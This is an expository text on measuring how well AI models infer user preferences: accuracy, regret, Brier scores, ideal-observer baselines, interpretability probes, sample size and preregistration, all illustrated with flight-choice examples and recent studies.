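Suppose avoiding a stop is worth $150 to a traveller. An experimenter tests three assistants on five held-out choices, each between a one-stop flight and a nonstop that costs $50, $100, $160, $170 or $250 more. The traveller picks the nonstop at $50 and $100 and the one-stop flight in the other three cases. Each assistant predicts the choices from its own estimate of what avoiding a stop is worth, and is equally confident in all five predictions.

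| Assistant | Estimate | Error in the weight | Accuracy | Average regret | Confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | $60 | 80% | $10 | 80% | 0.16 |
| B | $180 | $30 | 60% | $6 | 60% | 0.24 |
| C | $110 | $40 | 100% | $0 | 55% | 0.20 |

Held-out accuracy is the share of predictions that match the traveller's choices. Regret is the value the traveller would lose by taking the assistant's pick instead of their own favourite. Assistant A makes one mistake, rejecting a nonstop that costs $100 and is worth $150, so the traveller would lose $50, or $10 per choice. Assistant B makes two mistakes, but they would cost the traveller only $10 and $20.

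The Brier score is the average squared difference between the assistant's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if it was wrong. For assistant A it is (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 5 = 0.16. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. The Brier score is proper, so an assistant can expect to do best by stating the probability it actually holds.

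Each assistant is best on at least one measure. B has the most accurate weight estimate, C makes the most accurate predictions and has the least regret, and A has the best Brier score because C gives its correct answers such low confidence. B is also perfectly calibrated, since it states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, but it has the worst Brier score. Calibration only means that stated probabilities match how often the assistant is right, so an assistant with no information about the user's preferences can be calibrated by reporting chance-level confidence.

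The error in the weights is the hardest of these to interpret. With several weights, researchers usually square the differences, add them up and take the square root. They first need to put the weights on a common scale such as dollars, since choices reveal only the ratios between them. Even then, a large error in one feature's weight may be harmless if the options hardly differ on that feature. Regret is easy to calculate when the experimenter has assigned the preference in dollars, but for a participant's own preference it depends on an estimate. Accuracy needs only the choices, so it makes sense as the main score, with regret and the Brier score reported alongside it where the data allow.

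### Adjusting for guesswork and inconsistency

Claude's 74% in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment was hard to interpret without both a no-information baseline and a consistency ceiling. The adjusted score combines all three numbers:

adjusted score = (AI − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

For example, if the baseline is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, an AI that is right 70% of the time has an adjusted score of 50%.

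Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed this kind of ratio for economic theories, using prediction errors in place of accuracy. They note that 55% accuracy would be striking when using past returns to predict whether a stock will rise, but dismal when predicting the movement of the Earth. By their measure, a leading theory of how people value lotteries captured 95% of the predictable variation in their data, while the best model they tried for how people imitate random sequences captured only 24%.

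Adding easy questions that the AI, the baseline and the ceiling all get right raises every accuracy figure but leaves the adjusted score unchanged. Other changes to the questions do affect it. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the same theory could look more or less complete depending on which experiments they included.

Like PrefDisco's similar formula, the ratio magnifies small errors when the baseline is close to the ceiling. The baseline and ceiling are estimates, so the ratio's margin of error should account for uncertainty in both, as well as in the AI's score. An experimenter can calculate this margin by repeatedly drawing random samples of participants and recomputing the whole ratio for each sample.

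When an experimenter compares AIs, the choice of baseline can change which one scores higher. Suppose two AIs both reach 70% with a ceiling of 80%, but without information about the person one scores 40% and the other 60%. Measured from their own baselines, their adjusted scores are 75% and 50%. The first AI scores higher because it gained more from the evidence, even though it started with a poorer idea of what people generally want. To compare how well the two AIs predict people, the experimenter should use the same baseline for both, which gives them equal scores.

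Estimating the ceiling can be difficult too. Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table, which predicts each answer from other answers to the same question. This works when the data contain many answers to each distinct question, as in many laboratory experiments (Liang, 2025, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*). Otherwise, researchers can use the accuracy of a flexible machine-learning program to estimate the ceiling, but a better program might be more accurate. To build a lookup table for one traveller, an experimenter would have to ask that traveller the same questions repeatedly.

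### Building an ideal observer

An AI that has seen only one or two choices can't be expected to reach the consistency ceiling. To find out what those choices reveal, the experimenter can calculate an ideal observer's predictions.

Suppose a traveller chooses among three flights, described by price (from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest) and stops (0, 0.5 or 1 for none, one or two). Flight 1 is (0.2, 1), flight 2 is (0.3, 0.5) and flight 3 is (0.9, 0). The ideal observer knows that the traveller is one of four equally common types, and that travellers pick their favourite flight 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. The traveller picks flight 3, the expensive nonstop.

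| Type of traveller | θ (price, stops) | Favourite | Probability before | Chance of picking flight 3 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | (−1, 0) | Flight 1 | 25% | 10% | 5.6% |
| Compromiser | (−1, −1) | Flight 2 | 25% | 10% | 5.6% |
| Stop avoider | (0, −1) | Flight 3 | 25% | 80% | 44.4% |
| Big spender | (1, 0) | Flight 3 | 25% | 80% | 44.4% |

By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each type's earlier probability by the chance that this type would pick flight 3. That gives 0.025, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.45. Dividing each number by 0.45 gives the last column.

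The next set contains a cheap nonstop (0.1, 0), an expensive flight with two stops (0.9, 1) and a flight in between (0.5, 0.5). Everyone except the big spender prefers the cheap nonstop. Allowing for slips, the observer gives the traveller a 0.8 × 0.556 + 0.1 × 0.444 = 49% chance of picking it, compared with 41% for the expensive flight and 10% for the one in between.

Now suppose the traveller is a big spender and picks the expensive flight with two stops. The observer's recommendation was wrong, although it was the best anyone could make from that evidence. An AI that recommended the expensive flight gets a point for a lucky guess, but over many such travellers the same guess would lose points. Experimenters should therefore report how often an AI agrees with the traveller, which measures how useful its recommendations are, and how often it agrees with the ideal observer, which measures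 how well it used what it saw.

The AI and the observer can also recommend the same flight but assign it different probabilities. If an AI gives the three flights probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, it recommends the same flight as the observer, but with far too much confidence. The total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences, is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

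### Judging a decision by the information behind it

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) makes a similar argument about experiments on people. Taking an umbrella because rain is forecast may be the right decision even if the sky stays clear. The paper argues that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have made a better one with the information participants received. That information has to include how the researchers will score the answers and, unless the display already gives the relevant probabilities, how common the possible outcomes are.

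An analysis of 46 studies of people making decisions with help from AI found that 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition to justify such a conclusion. Only seven clearly used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to judge them.

Hullman and colleagues invent an example in which participants see election forecasts, decide whether to vote, and earn a bonus whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting costs nothing and has no effect on the simulation, so no decision is better than any other. The researchers in the example still conclude that one type of chart leads to better decisions, because it makes people's voting depend more on how close the race is.

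When an experiment provides enough information, the experimenter can look for the source of a poor score. Participants may start with the wrong idea of what is common, misread what they see, update their beliefs badly, or fail to act on what they believe. An AI that infers preferences can make the same four mistakes.

Researchers can take the requirement too far. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that a study that doesn't meet it can still show that one condition led to more correct answers than another. A fully specified problem may also have little to do with real life. If participants in the election study knew that their votes didn't count and that voting cost them money, the rational choice would be never to vote. Nobody can tell a real booking assistant exactly how common each preference is, so an AI that relies on this information may do well in the laboratory and badly with customers.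 An experimenter can measure how much the information helps by running one version that describes the population of travellers and one that doesn't.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong decisions

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI's regret into two parts. The researchers ask a model for a probability and, separately, for a decision. The belief loss is the regret the model would incur by acting on its stated probability. The rest, which they call the optimization residual, comes from taking a different action.

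Suppose booking a nonstop flight gains a traveller $60 if they mind stops and loses them $40 if they don't. If the evidence supports a 60% chance that they mind, booking it is worth 0.6 × $60 − 0.4 × $40 = $20 on average.

| Stated chance that the traveller minds stops | Decision | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Don't book | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| 60% | Don't book | $20 | $0 | $20 |
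| 30% | Book | $0 | $20 | −$20 |

In the last row, the AI makes the right decision despite stating the wrong probability. Perhaps the probability it stated is not the one it used.

Sun and colleagues tested 2026 models on problems where the answer followed from a table of past cases. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when there was at most one feature to consider. With five features, their choices incurred regret, mostly because their beliefs were wrong. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 had trouble with the decisions even in the simplest problems. When told the probabilities, it still made the decision they implied only 87–90% of the time.

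These problems did not involve preferences, but the results suggest that older findings on inference may understate what current models can do. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (2026), which separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions, likewise found that extended reasoning greatly improved models' conclusions but only modestly improved their choice of evidence.

A model can draw good inferences from evidence and still be overconfident. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models from around 2024 by giving them a series of coin flips and measuring the probability each assigned to heads on the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability after eight heads in ten flips is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%. The larger models were better at telling biased coins apart, but their predictions were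 often too close to 0 or 100%. Accuracy would not reveal this overconfidence, because probabilities of 75% and 98% both count as predicting heads.

In another task, the models were given a person's film ratings, inferred which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted the rating of a new film. The larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions did not reliably improve to match. Samanta and colleagues' ideal observer used how often each type gave each rating, while the models were given only the averages, so some of the gap between them was unavoidable, and a fair comparison would give both the same information.

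### Five rounds of flight choices

Qiu and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of language models with an ideal observer in a preference task. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the simulated user preferred. After every round, the researchers also tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights, without feedback and in separate copies of the conversation so that the tests could not influence later rounds.

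The study tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 and had 720 people play the assistant, 15 for each of 48 simulated users. The table shows the five strongest models. The adjusted score uses random guessing (33%) as the baseline and the ideal observer (81%) as the ceiling.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds | Adjusted score after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% | 14% |
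| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% | 52% |
| People | 39% | 47% | 29% |
| Ideal observer | 58% | 81% | 100% |

People learned more from the extra rounds than most of the models but still finished far below the observer. Their adjusted score is approximate because the 81% figure is for all 624 simulated users rather than their 48.

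Hullman and colleagues' standard raises a problem with the models' scores. The ideal observer started with the information that liking high fares was as common as disliking them. The prompt gave the models only the information that the user had specific preferences, not how common each one was. A model that assumed people wanted low fares lost points, although that assumption is sensible for real travellers. However, a wrong starting assumption should matter less as evidence accumulates, and most models barely improved. Qiu and colleagues also tried 30 rounds, step-by-step reasoning prompts and flights described as plain numbers, and none helped much. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from poor updating.

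One limit of the observer is that it assumes users never choose by mistake, so each choice rules out every set of weights that doesn't fit. Another is that it recommends the flight with the highest expected reward, which isn't always the one most likely to be the user's favourite. Suppose it has narrowed the user down to a stop avoider or a big spender, equally likely, and the flights are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5). The stop avoider likes the first flight best, and the big spender likes the second best. But the expected rewards are 0, 0 and 0.2, so the observer recommends the third, which is neither user's favourite. An observer designed to maximise accuracy might therefore score slightly above 81%.

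### Training on good guesses instead of right answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models in two ways. One version of each model learned to imitate an assistant that always recommended the user's true favourite. The other learned to imitate the ideal observer, including its mistakes. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on true answers | Trained on the ideal observer |
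|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same order on all three tests, although Qwen's two trained versions were only three points apart on shopping.

Training a model to imitate the observer, which is often wrong, works better than training it on answers that are always right. In the first round, the right answer depends on a preference the model has no evidence about, so nothing in the conversation could teach it to give that answer. The observer's recommendation always follows from the evidence so far, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that imitating it teaches a model to stay uncertain and update.

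The models were trained only on flights with four features, so the other tests measure transfer. The hotel task had the same structure with different features, whereas the shopping task used real product descriptions and users with goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt. Training directly on shopping still worked better than training on flights. The models also improved on flights with two to eight features and, unlike untrained Gemma, became sensitive to how much a choice revealed.

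With real people as users, the models trained on the observer did better than the observer. People's choices didn't always fit the preferences they had stated, and an observer that assumes no slips can rule out someone's true preference after one careless click. Because an observer is ideal only if its assumptions are true, experimenters working with human participants should give it a realistic rate of slips, estimated from repeated questions, and check how much the results change with other rates.

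### Looking inside the model

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the trained versions of Gemma to find out why training on the observer worked better than training on true answers. In the fifth round, the model trained on the observer matched the observer's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true answers.

They also changed the evidence in ways that should or shouldn't matter. Putting the earlier rounds in a different order doesn't change what they reveal about θ, and it made no significant difference to either model. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one had no significant effect on agreement either, but replacing three lowered it. These changes also affected the observer's own ability to predict what the user wanted:

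| Evidence | Observer picks the user's favourite |
|---|---|
| Original or reordered | 81% |
| One random choice | 68% |
| Three random choices | 42% |

An AI that scored 42% on the noisiest version would do as well as the ideal observer, even though that is far below a perfect score.

The model trained on the observer also made more sensible mistakes than the model trained on true answers. When it disagreed with the observer, it gave an average probability of 52% to the observer's second choice and 17% to the observer's last choice. The corresponding figures for the model trained on true answers were 48% and 26%.

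Tsvilodub and colleagues trained their decoders, called linear probes, to predict the observer's probabilities from a model's internal activity. From about the 15th of the model's 42 layers onwards, the probes worked for both trained models, though better for the one trained on the observer, and hardly at all for the untrained one. The researchers then put the decoded beliefs into the observer's formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the observer rose only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on it, but from 69% to 78% for the model trained on true answers, which had left more of its internal information unused when making its own recommendations.

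A decoder can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the beliefs. They averaged the internal activity from 500 examples in which the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as a liking for high prices, and blended this average into the model's activity in other conversations. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change whenever the observer's would change with the same belief, and otherwise stay the same. Counting both kinds of case equally, the model trained on the observer responded correctly 77% of the time, and the model trained on true answers 52%, close to chance. Blending in random activity of the same strength had almost no effect.

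Finally, they transferred beliefs between the models. Giving the other model the beliefs of the model trained on the observer raised its score from 52% to 61%. The reverse transfer lowered the observer-trained model's score from 77% to 61%. The two models therefore seem to differ both in their beliefs and in how they use them.

Tests like these can help show whether a wrong recommendation came from a wrong belief or from failing to apply a correct one. They can also show that a model's recommendations depend on something that corresponds to a preference.

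Internal tests can't prove that a model calculates as the observer does. Editing a single layer at a single position had no effect, so the researchers had to change eight layers across 33 positions, and such a broad edit reveals little about how the model combines its beliefs. They also chose the layers that worked best for the model trained on the observer, which may have put the other model at a disadvantage. A probe may find nothing even when the information is present, because the model could store it in a form that a simple decoder can't read. The tests also require access to the model's internal activity, which companies seldom give outsiders. A model could hold an accurate belief about a simulated user with four weights and still misjudge a person, so internal tests can supplement tests on held-out choices but not replace them.

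### How many participants are enough

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether one AI is right 70% of the time and another 65%, with a separate group of people for each. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and want at least an 80% chance (called power) of detecting one that does. These two requirements contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 to the standard formula:

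n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370 choices per group.

The difference is squared in the denominator, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many choices.

The formula assumes that all the choices are independent. If each person makes 13 choices, they aren't, because an AI that has misunderstood someone will tend to get several of that person's choices wrong. Suppose the correlation between results for the same person is 0.05. The experimenter then has to multiply the number of choices by

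1 + (13 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.6,

which gives about 2,200 choices, or 169 people per group. Treating the choices as independent would have suggested 106 people, too few for the intended power.

Asking each person more questions helps less and less. The experimenter needs 119 people per group with 26 questions each, 95 with 50 questions, and at least 69 even with unlimited questions. These figures assume a correlation of 0.05, which a pilot study can estimate better.

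A more efficient design has both AIs predict the same choices from the same transcripts. Suppose the better AI alone is right on 12.5% of the choices and the other alone is right on 7.5%, so the difference is still five points. Then about 620 choices in total are enough, before adjusting for several choices per person. This design can compare how well AIs interpret evidence, but not how well they ask questions.

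Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating an experiment before running it. The ideal observer helps because the experimenter can calculate its accuracy with and without the evidence. If five rounds of choices raise its accuracy only from 65% to 67%, the experiment is unlikely to show that any AI learned from them, and the experimenter should find more revealing questions before recruiting participants.

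### Fixing the plan in advance

Each of the three assistants in the five-choice example came out ahead on some measure, so an experimenter who chose the measure after seeing the results could declare any of them the winner. With four unrelated measures and no real difference between two AIs, the chance that at least one measure shows a difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Real measures overlap, which lowers this chance, but trying several prompts, baselines or groups of participants raises it.

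Preregistration means publishing the plan, with a date, before collecting the data. For an experiment on preference inference, the plan should include the main score, the baseline, the method for estimating the ceiling, the assumptions built into the ideal observer, and the number of participants. It should also include a rule for when to stop recruiting, because checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant difference makes false findings much more likely.

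The plan should specify the AI as it does the participants, fixing the model version, prompt, settings and number of runs. Otherwise, because rerunning a model costs almost nothing, an experimenter could easily try 20 prompts and report the best. Any tuning should use a separate set of people, because held-out choices are no longer a fair test once they have guided the choice of prompt.

Exclusion rules should be precise enough for a stranger to apply without using judgement, such as "exclude anyone who fails two of the four practice choices" rather than "exclude inattentive participants". Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the AI's predictions should apply them. The plan should also include an analysis of all participants, because exclusions can change the result. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion study, the result depended heavily on excluding 224 games.

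Unexpected problems will still come up, such as a faulty screen or a question that everyone misreads. The experimenter can then depart from the plan, as long as they disclose the change and also report the result of the original analysis. Patterns the experimenter notices only afterwards are also worth reporting, but as ideas to test on new participants.
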